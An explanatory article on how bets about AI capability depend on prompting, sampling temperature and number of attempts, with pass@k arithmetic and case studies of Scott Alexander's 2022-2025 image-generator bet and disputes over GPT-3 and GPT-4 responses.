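# Settling bets on AI capability when the result depends on prompting, sampling and effort

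## What a capability bet measures and why effort changes the answer

A capability bet is a wager on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some task, usually by some date. In 2022, for example, two people privately bet $100 on whether an image generator would correctly draw a few awkward scenes by 2025, with ten tries at each scene. Forecasting platforms host public versions of these bets. A user writes a question ("Will an AI system do X before 2028?"), other users post probabilities or trade shares that pay out on a yes, and someone rules on the answer after the deadline.

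That ruling is called the resolution. The resolver is the person, panel or platform that makes the ruling, and the resolution criteria are the written terms for making it. Careful parties write down the task, the date, which systems count, what evidence the resolver will look at (an output, a contest result, a published score) and what happens if that evidence never appears.

Settling a bet on rain is mostly clerical work, because a rain gauge gives the same reading whoever holds it. A language model's result can depend on who runs the test. One person might word a request badly, try once and get nonsense, while a colleague who adds two examples and tries three times gets the right answer from the same model. Elicitation is everything people do to get a model to show an ability: prompts, examples, settings, repeated attempts, tools and further training. The elicitation gap is the difference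 between a model's score at one level of effort and its score with more. If the terms of a bet don't specify the elicitation, the two sides are betting partly on the model and partly on how hard somebody will try.

### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a mathematical function. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the function scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete.

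Sampling is the picking step. Because the software draws from probabilities, the same prompt can give different answers. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the usual rule gives that token the probability

exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 2, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.2. At temperatures near zero, it gives almost the same answer each time.

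The prompt is the text the model receives. The user often types only part of it, because companies put their own instructions in front. A model may also run inside a scaffold, which is software that writes prompts, runs tools, repeats attempts and selects answers. The inference budget is the limit on the tokens, time or money used while the model works on a task. One common way to use this budget is best-of-n, which means producing n outputs and submitting one chosen by a stated method.

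When the terms of a bet give only a product name, the resolver cannot tell how much of the surrounding machinery the parties meant to include in "the model". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the bare function. They treat sampling settings, hidden instructions and other scaffolding as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. They also concede that the line is largely a convention. It makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every test, and a complex enough scaffold makes a new model. A participant in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion thread, made a similar point about testing in practice, arguing that switching on best-of ranking changes which algorithm is being tested.

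### Three claims inside "the model can do X"

The claim that a model can do X may mean that it does X with one particular prompt and particular settings. In a fixed-prompt bet, the parties agree on the wording and settings in advance, then run the model. The result can settle the bet for either side. If the temperature is above zero, they also have to agree how many runs count and how many must succeed, since "it works with this prompt" has no definite meaning when the prompt works 40% of the time. They learn only about that prompt and those settings, because a reworded prompt might have given the opposite result.

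It may instead mean that some prompt, within stated limits, makes the model succeed. This is an any-prompt bet, and one working prompt wins it. Harding and Sharadin think that machine-learning practitioners mostly have a similar claim in mind, that a model has an ability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds across a range of questions of the right kind. An any-prompt bet on a single task usually doesn't require the model to succeed reliably.

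Or it may mean that ordinary users, with their usual prompts, reliably get X. A single success or failure can't settle this, so the parties need to run a sample of realistic prompts several times each and compare the success rate with a threshold they chose beforehand. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability similarly, as average performance over a range of questions and prompts that stays well above a baseline and holds up when the wording changes slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, must produce similar results under identical conditions to be reliable. For a commercial chatbot, Harding and Sharadin would vary only the prompt, since users control nothing else.

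The verdict on one model can depend on the claim being tested. Suppose the agreed prompt fails, one wording in forty works, and the public mostly types the other thirty-nine. Then it is false that the model succeeds on the agreed prompt, true that some prompt gets it to succeed, and false that it usually succeeds for the public.

Philosophers have long had the same trouble deciding what people can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes someone who rolls a six with a fair die. She was able to roll it in a thin sense, but she had no control over the die. The same article gives Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. *Abilities and Success*, a philosophy paper, describes a tension that also affects bets, since bettors write "can" before the deadline and argue about it afterwards. A surfer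 who says beforehand that she can surf a wave makes a strong claim, that doing so is within her control. Once she has surfed it, denying that she could seems silly.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

In July 2020, weeks after OpenAI began letting outsiders test its language model GPT-3, the essayist Gwern reminded users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that the prompt and sampling settings matter a lot, and that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed", Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. In a blog post titled *GPT-3*, Arram Sabeti likewise wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. To show how much wording matters, Sabeti had the model write five story openings from each of four slightly different prompts.

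The asymmetry arises because the any-prompt claim is only that some prompt works. One working prompt proves it, but refuting it would require ruling out every possible prompt.

Failures give information only about the prompt that produced them, so the limit they place on the success rate does not carry over to another wording. If each attempt has probability p of success, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. After 20 straight failures, a success rate above about 14% is hard to believe, because it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. After 100, the limit falls to about 3%, but it never reaches zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that when there are no successes, the usual formulas put both the estimated success rate and its estimated error at zero, which wrongly suggests certainty.

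Even repeated tests of a single prompt can provide less information about it than they seem to. One reply in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes a prompt for which the model's most likely answer is wrong. At temperature zero, GPT-3 will return that answer every time, so a thousand failures provide no more information than one. Sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the results could still give the right answer almost always.

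The parties can solve this by limiting the search. For example, they could give three named people ten hours in total and at most twenty attempts per prompt, and resolve the bet as no if nobody succeeds within those limits. This settles whether anyone found a working prompt, though one they missed may still exist. The result is still valid if the parties wrote the bet about whether someone "finds" a working prompt rather than whether one "exists".

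### Lucky sampling and heavy prompting

*Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* opens with the worry that people who retry until something works can easily fool themselves. Users could undo and retry at will. They shared the interesting transcripts and left out the boring failures, and readers then passed on the best of what they saw. The reply in the thread was that the opposite error is far bigger, because selection may make outputs that occur once in a hundred tries look typical, but bad prompting and sampling can make good outputs that would otherwise occur every time occur only once in billions of tries. Both sides have a point, but about different claims. Selective posting badly distorts what an ordinary user should expect. It does much less damage to an any-prompt claim, because a genuine success still counts however many failures went unposted.

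A more philosophical objection is that a model doesn't have an ability that shows up only by lucky sampling. Harding and Sharadin argue this with an imaginary model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could give any answer that a real model gives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. It would therefore win every any-prompt bet that allows unlimited attempts, which makes the verdict worthless. The problem also arises with few attempts, since someone guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

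Heavy prompting raises a separate problem, because the prompt may supply the answer. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but this doesn't show that it can add. Their test changes the input in two ways. If 23 is replaced with 24, the answer should change, and if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus", it should stay the same. A model that is adding passes both checks, while one following the user's instruction prints 57 each time and fails the first. They admit that the test has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change of wording changes the task.

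Harding and Sharadin do not object to heavy prompting as such. Worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step, improve a model's performance across many tasks, and they take this to mean that testers are better drawing out an ability the model already had. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, a tennis player who can serve only on a good court in light wind has a "local" ability to serve, meaning one she can exercise in few circumstances. An ability that needs a page of careful instructions is local in the same sense. This is a good reason to doubt the ordinary-user claim but not the any-prompt claim, as long as the prompt does not contain the answer.

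*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success probability, under a limited computing budget, to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". A bet can make a similar distinction by allowing only a few attempts. If a model's true success rate were one in a thousand, ten attempts would produce a success only about 1% of the time, so a success within ten is decent evidence that the rate is a good deal higher. That reasoning fails if a hundred people each made ten attempts and only the one who succeeded came forward. Luck is therefore a decisive objection to an any-prompt bet with unlimited attempts, but a much weaker one if the bet limits the total number of attempts by everyone who tries.

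### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that every attempt succeeds is p^k, and the literature confusingly writes this one as pass^k. For ten attempts:

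| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 7% | 52% | almost 0% |
| 17% | 84% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 60% |

A model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so it is a slight favourite in a bet that requires one success. If the bet instead requires all ten tries to succeed, even a model with a 95% success rate has a 40% chance of failing at least once and losing the bet.

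The rates of 0.5%, 17% and 90% come from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on three short exercises. Its programs worked 90% of the time when the task was to add one to every number in a list, 17% when it was to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when it was to decode a simple scrambling of text. With a hundred attempts at the decoder, Codex would have a 39% chance of at least one success, according to the formula.

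The result of a capability bet can depend on how an answer is chosen from several samples and on the sampling temperature. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that has already seen the tests choose the best of k samples. A further-trained version of Codex wrote at least one correct program in a hundred for 77.5% of their problems, but when they submitted only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. A bet on "best of 100" could therefore resolve either way depending on the selection method. The best temperature also changed with the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because extra attempts help only if they differ. Terms that allow ten attempts but fix the temperature near zero remove most of the benefit of the extra attempts.

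Pass@k with an unchanged prompt measures how much retries help with that prompt, but not how well other prompts would work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats at least one success in three attempts as capability and three successes in three as reliability. Scores fall by a factor of two to three from the first measure to the second. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) takes a wide gap like this as a sign that success depends heavily on which path the agent happens to explore.

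### Estimating the rates from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p in advance. The parties run the model n times, count c successes, and estimate. Putting c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k seems natural, but the result is too low on average, because the curve bends downwards and so underestimates of p cost more than overestimates gain. Chen and colleagues use this estimator instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

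where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs, out of the n on record, that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them consist only of failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The natural but biased method gives 49%.

The matching estimator for success in all k attempts is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n trials. A single estimate can be far off when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, takes an agent with eight successes in ten trials and computes a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row, against 100% for at least one success in eight. The paper interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that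 chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The estimator is correct on average, but with ten trials and k = 8 it can only return 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Bettors who care about long unbroken runs of success should therefore use many more trials than the length of the run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks and counted system errors and lost connections to the model as failures. Bettors also need to agree beforehand on how to count such errors.

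Averages over many tasks can also mislead. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Applying the formula to that average gives a 4% chance of three successes in three attempts, but the correct figure, calculated task by task, is 13%. Real agents' success rates can vary far more between tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash passed 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three tries and 31% all three times. If every task had been equally hard, an agent that passed 54% at least once would have passed only about 1% all three times. The agent evidently did some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so the result of a bet on it would depend more on the choice of task than on luck.

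### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume independent attempts, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that correlations between runs often make real results deviate from p^k. Ten attempts near temperature zero amount to little more than one. Attempts within a single conversation influence each other because the model reads its earlier answers as part of the prompt. A service outage can make several runs fail together.

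Using the same prompt for every attempt can lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose half of all reasonable wordings give a 14% success rate and the other half never work, so the average is 7%. Ten attempts with a new random wording each time succeed at least once 52% of the time, as in the table. Ten attempts with a single randomly chosen wording do so only 39% of the time, because half the time that wording never works.

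The most common departure from a constant p goes the other way, because a person who reads each failure and rewrites the prompt tends to succeed more often with later attempts. Anyone who uses the first prompt's success rate to price an any-prompt bet will then underestimate the chance of a yes.

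## The bet on image generators, 2022 to 2025

The $100 bet on image generators grew out of Scott Alexander's attempt to design a stained-glass window in 2022. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was using DALL-E 2, a new image generator from OpenAI. He asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. One result was a creature that was half woman and half raven. DALL-E 2 usually drew the right things but combined them incorrectly. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to give each object the right properties and put objects in the right relation to each other.

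Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that solving them looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI with general human-level intelligence, and offered to bet. Alexander explained why he accepted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of this kind of AI, had published lists of easy questions that OpenAI's language models got wrong, and later models got most of them right. Alexander tried nine of Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and counted five to seven correct answers, "depending on how strict you want to be", an uncertainty that soon affected his own bet too.

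### The terms

In the Astral Codex Ten comment thread where they struck the bet, Alexander first offered $100 on the raven picture alone. Vitor wanted three successes out of five prompts of similar complexity, from different domains. Alexander then wrote five:

| Prompt | Style | Who and where | What else the picture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Stained glass | Woman in a library | A raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth |
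| Cat | Oil painting | Man in a factory | He is looking at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Llama | Digital art | Child in a desert | The child is riding a llama with a bell on its tail |
| Fox | 3D render | Astronaut in space | The astronaut is holding a fox wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | Pixel art | Farmer in a cathedral | The farmer is holding a red basketball |

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander would choose, and make ten images from each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images showed the scene "correct in every particular", and otherwise Vitor would win. If they disagreed, the judge would be Gwern, the essayist who had argued in 2020 that failed prompts prove little, with someone called Cassander in reserve. If they couldn't get access to the best model, they would look at its public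 demos, and no money would change hands unless they agreed that one bettor was obviously right.

This fixed-prompt bet, with ten tries per prompt, sets a high standard for the winning image but requires very little consistency from the generator. If every image had the same chance of being right, Alexander would have even odds of winning at a success rate of only about 7%, because ten tries would give him roughly an even chance on each prompt. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 made much the same point, noting that three good pictures out of fifty is a hit rate of 6%.

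The terms are careful for something written in a comment thread, but they have several gaps, all of which mattered within three months. They leave open whether Alexander had to name his model before seeing its pictures, and whether he could win before the test date. They have no rule for a model that refuses a prompt. One reader also asked whether the parties would accept odd but grammatical readings, such as an astronaut wearing the lipstick.

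### The win Alexander claimed in September 2022

Alexander began trying to win the bet almost at once, asking in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 230* whether any reader had access to Parti, a new image model from Google. A Google employee got permission to run the prompts through Parti and Imagen, another Google model that the public couldn't use. Alexander announced the result in September, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen managed three of the five prompts, Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none, but he forgot to test Midjourney.

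Parti produced a third correct scene in its eleventh image, which didn't count because the terms allowed only ten. Any limit on attempts will produce near misses like this, and they are weak evidence about the model. If Parti's true success rate on that prompt was one in eleven, a fresh batch of ten would contain a success about 61% of the time. Parti might also have failed one of the other two prompts with a fresh batch.

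Alexander credited Imagen with the cat, the llama and the farmer. Imagen would not generate people, so the prompts asked for robots, and only a little hat identified the last robot as a farmer. Alexander gave it "a break" because asking for a robot had complicated the task. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, which put its farmer in front of the cathedral rather than inside it. He failed that picture, though he wrote that a kind judge would pass it. If he had been as strict with Imagen, it would have scored two at most.

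His readers on Astral Codex Ten were not convinced. One commenter gave Imagen one and a half out of five, calling the llama borderline and the farmer a clear failure. Another gave it one and argued that changing a prompt should be an automatic fail because it leaves "too many degrees of freedom", but still expected a model to reach three fairly soon.

Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked ten of its professional raters to judge the pictures. Surge AI reported that only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting the best image. The raters split five to five on the best llama. None of them accepted any of the fox or farmer pictures, and the raven also failed. Even if the tie had counted as a pass, Imagen would have passed only two prompts, so its failure on the farmer was enough to defeat the claim.

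Surge also had twenty raters compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E, without telling them which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two, the fox and the farmer, though only slightly on the farmer. Alexander had scored the farmer as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2.

Surge seems to have worked from the pictures on the blog, since it remarked that Alexander might have sharper versions in which the fox's lipstick was visible. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander said that Google had sent him ten images per prompt and that he had published four, but that the other six didn't change much. He had made sure the four included the best of the ten, so leaving out the rest is unlikely to have hurt him.

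In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) accused Google of showing off its model to a friendly writer while ignoring requests from sceptical scientists. Alexander replied that he had begged for the test himself and that any fault was his. Marcus also objected that five prompts were too few, that one success in ten was a lenient standard, and that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best. He contrasted Alexander's five prompts with Winoground, a test of compositionality with 1,600 items by his count, on which people scored about 90% and none of the models did much better than chance.

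The first two objections concern what a win would prove about AI, not who owed whom $100, since Vitor had agreed to five prompts and ten tries. Alexander conceded that Marcus had a point about how much anyone can learn from five examples. The objection about trying several models does affect the bet. If four models each had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 59%. The terms let Alexander decide which model was best but didn't say whether he could decide after seeing the pictures.

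Alexander accepted Chen's analysis, and the bet stayed open. He wrote "I retract my claim to have won" in a statement that Marcus added to his article.

### Robots, tails, hats and the colour of a ball

In 2022 Alexander called the robots a "not-in-the-original-bet demand", but in July 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he wrote that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". The terms posted in June 2022 contain no such clause. Vitor may have agreed to one later, but Alexander doesn't say when.

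The swap changes how hard the prompts are. Pictures of men in top hats are common, so a generator given a man, a cat and a top hat tends to put the hat on the man. Several of Alexander's readers suspected that using a robot instead would make this mistake less likely. One of them tried a more explicit version of the cat prompt on DALL-E mini, a much weaker generator. All nine pictures had the hat on the man when the prompt included a man, while two of nine were correct when it included a robot. Another reader ran the original wording on DALL-E with a robot and got eight pictures with the hat on the robot, so the swap did not guarantee success. It probably made the farmer prompt harder, since robot farmers are rare.

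These samples are tiny, but they are reason enough to treat the robot prompts as different prompts. Under a strict reading of the terms, Imagen couldn't have taken the test at all. At least one reader favoured the more generous reading that nobody had foreseen Google's policy and Alexander shouldn't suffer for it. That seems a fair reason to allow robots, but it doesn't excuse a robot that fails to look like a farmer, because the prompt still included the word "farmer".

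Some of Surge's raters doubted that the globe near the llama's rear end was a bell, and some couldn't tell whether it was attached to the llama or in the robot's hand. The bet's terms were written for a single judge, so they had no rule for a panel that split evenly.

Grammatically, either the man or the cat could be wearing the top hat, and either the astronaut or the fox could be wearing the lipstick. Accepting both readings would have helped Alexander as early as June 2022. DALL-E 2's pictures from that month put the lipstick on the astronaut, so they could have counted as a success on a prompt that everyone agreed the model had failed. Alexander scored it at zero, so he too was using the stricter reading. Surge's raters noticed the ambiguity of the hat in 2022, and it affected their comparison of the two models. In 2024 they agreed that the cat was more likely to be the one wearing it.

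The colour of the basketball matters because basketballs are normally orange. A model that draws an orange one has produced the usual colour instead of the one in the prompt, which is the kind of failure the bet was about. Most of Imagen's basketballs looked orange to Surge's raters, and the same complaint came up again in 2024 and 2025.

Sources differ even on the size of the stake. It was $100 according to the original terms and Alexander's 2025 account, but Surge wrote that Alexander stood to win $3,000 and didn't explain the figure.

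### Forecasting Edwin Chen's verdict

The bet's terms gave Chen no role. He stepped in because Alexander's readers were arguing. Alexander deferred to him, and other people then began to treat him as the judge. In December 2022 the forecasting platform Metaculus made this explicit when it opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), whose full title ended with "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction".

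Naming a resolver made the question easy to settle, but forecasters now had to predict both how good image models would be by the end of 2023 and how Chen would grade them. The 85 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a yes at 90%. According to Alexander, users of prediction markets put it at 62%.

Chen (2024) published his verdict on 8 January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. His team had made ten images per prompt with each model and shown them to five raters. Because these models could draw people, the team went back to the original prompts. Midjourney failed on all fifty of its images. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, with nine of its ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images correct. The llama never had a bell on or near its tail, the raven never had a key, and no fox image was fully correct. Metaculus resolved its question as no.

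DALL-E 3 therefore got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%. If all the prompts were equally hard, about a third of that rate would have given Alexander even odds, and 22% would almost certainly have won him the bet. DALL-E 3 fell short because nearly all its correct pictures were for the cat prompt.

Traders were furious. "Are you kidding me?" one wrote, and another called Chen an asshole. Their best case rests on two of the fox pictures, which Chen admitted might be controversial. He had asked people who write prompts for a living to describe them without seeing the prompt. In one, they saw a fox wearing red lipstick and floating in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they took the red at its mouth for a cherry or a tongue. Each picture had only half of what the prompt required, and the terms required all of it in a single image.

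Blind descriptions can be too harsh a test, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. In 2022, Surge asked people to describe one of Imagen's cat pictures without seeing the prompt. The sample of answers it published mentioned neither a factory nor a robot looking at the cat, although most of its raters had accepted some of the cat pictures when they could see the prompt. But the descriptions of the two foxes contradicted the prompt, which is much stronger evidence of failure than an omission.

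The forecasters also had fair warning of how Chen would grade, because he had published his raters' objections to Imagen's farmer, llama and basketballs three months before the question opened. A forecaster could be right that DALL-E 3 was a huge improvement and still lose money by ignoring those standards. There is little sign that Chen wanted the answer to be no. In 2022 Surge had predicted that models would soon get all five prompts right, and in 2024 Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025. Alexander passed on the verdict in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311*, reporting that the models were "not quite there".

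### GPT-4o and Gwern's ruling

The next serious candidate was Google's Imagen 3, in late 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave it four out of five, with only the raven wrong. The post used at most four images per prompt and called Chen "a very strict grader" who might object to the colour of the basketball. Alexander gave the December pictures three, because he couldn't see any lipstick on the fox. Either score was enough to win, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm the win, so he decided to let the bet run to its deadline.

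On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander judged that it got all five right, each on the first try. This time he asked Gwern, the judge named in the terms, who agreed that Alexander had "clearly won". Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which makes red look more orange. At least one reader still thought the ball was plainly orange.

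| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | 1 | Surge AI |
| September 2022 | Parti | 2 | Alexander |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern confirming the win |

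Five first-try successes are much stronger evidence than the bet required. A model with a success rate below about 55% would achieve this less than 5% of the time, whereas a 7% success rate would have given Alexander even odds of winning.

Marcus accepted the result but disputed what followed from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them, and that success on a few known prompts doesn't amount to mastery of compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

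Training on the five prompts is unlikely to explain the whole result. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, which is about as complicated as the scenes in the bet. In a reply in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who was apparently Alexander said that he had tried other prompts of the same difficulty and that models did about as well on them. But GPT-4o became unreliable when scenes had more parts. When Alexander tried a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, the image came out slightly wrong.

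### Whether the strict judges were right

Alexander came to think that they were. In 2025, he wrote that the earlier models had been "blundering about" and getting some scenes right by coincidence, whereas "4o just works".

He reached the right verdict, but coincidence was a poor reason for it, because the terms allowed ten tries per prompt and were designed to accept lucky pictures. DALL-E 3 got the farmer right in only two of ten tries, and Chen properly counted that as a pass. Imagen's farmer deserved to fail because it didn't look like a farmer, and Alexander himself had written the strict requirement that a picture be "correct in every particular".

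The timing was another reason to be strict in 2022. Wrongly ruling against Alexander then would only have delayed him, since he had almost three more years to produce better pictures, whereas wrongly ruling for him would have taken Vitor's money and ended the bet on the strength of pictures that most raters rejected. That argument would no longer have applied on the last day, when a wrong ruling against Alexander would have been final. But by then he would have won even if Gwern had rejected the basketball picture and one more.

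## Predictions about GPT-3 and GPT-4 that turned on a "reasonable response"

The judges of the image bet could at least check for listed details, such as the raven, the shoulder and the key. Predictions about language models often have no such list, because they only require the model to reply with sensible text. People argued for years about what counted as sensible from GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Both models are now obsolete, so this section uses their results only as examples of how people scored them.

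### Nonsense questions and "yo be real"

In 2020 the blogger Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal Turing test. GPT-3 did well on plain factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. But it also answered questions that made no sense, replying that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

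Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, argued that the prompt was at fault because GPT-3 was continuing a conversation and the prompt didn't specify what the AI in that conversation could and couldn't do. He added an introduction saying that a brilliant AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then replied "yo be real" to the question about bonks. According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post about the dispute, he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky.

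The result also depended on the temperature. GPT-3 gave "yo" a 36% probability as the first token of its reply, about twice that of the next most likely token. At temperature zero it would therefore output "yo be real" every time, but at temperature 1 its reply would start with "yo" only about a third of the time.

The blog post also includes a larger test, run at temperature zero with a longer prompt containing six examples of nonsense. GPT-3 spotted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and treated 29 of 36 sensible ones as sensible. The one nonsense question it missed asked for the volume of a square, which many people would also miss.

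Those scores depend on what the tester chose to count. A reply passed if it treated a sensible question as sensible, even if the answer was false, so GPT-3 got credit for saying that a person can walk to Mars. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a hard drive works. The only examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, so the tester added two sensible ones, asked again and counted the new answer as a success. The total also leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" Counting all eight would have lowered its score on sensible questions from 81% to 70%.

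The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He told it to answer if it could, to say "I don't know" if a question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and to say "yo be real" to pure nonsense. He was responding to a user of the forum LessWrong who had reported success with a similar prompt. Davis published every question he ran with his prompt. GPT-3 said "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an answer, it got five right and two wrong. Davis thought it told the three kinds of question apart better than chance, on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

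Davis's extra option didn't cause the rejections. When he ran some of the questions with the LessWrong user's exact wording, GPT-3 still said "yo be real" to the ones it had rejected, and gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". But Davis also noticed that people might well say "be real" to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. A judge who marks that reply wrong for the question about Dutch paintings is therefore applying a stricter standard than people use in ordinary speech.

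Cammarata and Davis were both right. Cammarata had shown that a prompt can get GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions, and a few successes are enough to establish that, as Gwern had argued. Davis was testing whether GPT-3 could distinguish sensible questions from nonsense ones. Such a test needs both kinds, since a model that answered "yo be real" to everything would get a perfect score on the nonsense questions.

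### The chess variant

In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong thread asked *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do*. One commenter proposed asking it about a version of chess in which pawns can move up to six squares on their first move. GPT-4 would have to explain how this changes the balance and strategy of the game. The commenter put 70% on it failing and, unusually, wrote out examples of answers that would pass or fail. They included these:

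| Example answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bringing out a knight is riskier, because a pawn can attack it at once by moving three squares | Pass |
| A pawn with a clear path can promote to a queen in one move, so players will be wary of leaving their home rank undefended | Pass |
| It's easier to make a diagonal line of pawns, and the early game becomes more aggressive | Pass |
| Pawns become more powerful | Fail: close to a tautology |
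| Players will need new strategies | Fail: too vague |
| Bishops become more valuable | Fail: no reason given |

As far as the commenter knew, nobody had ever played this game, so an answer could pass even if it later proved wrong. It only had to make a point that wasn't immediately obvious and give a plausible reason for it.

These terms are much better than "gives a sensible answer", but they still left room for argument. Another commenter got GPT-3 to answer in the voice of someone called Magnus. The commenter thought one claim in the reply, that attacks with massed pawns would be easier, seemed correct and important, but found the others doubtful. The terms had no rule for an answer that mixes good and bad points. The same commenter wrote that "more aggressive advances", a claim in a second reply, was surely true but maybe trivial, although a more aggressive early game was part of one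 of the passing examples.

The next year, someone posted answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4. One answer was that opening with the king's pawn would become less effective, because the opponent could advance a pawn to block it. Black can already do that in ordinary chess, so the reason has nothing to do with the new rule, though a non-player might find it convincing. Another answer was that pawns would promote more easily, which is close to one of the passing examples. Nobody in the thread ruled on either answer, so the 70% forecast was never scored.

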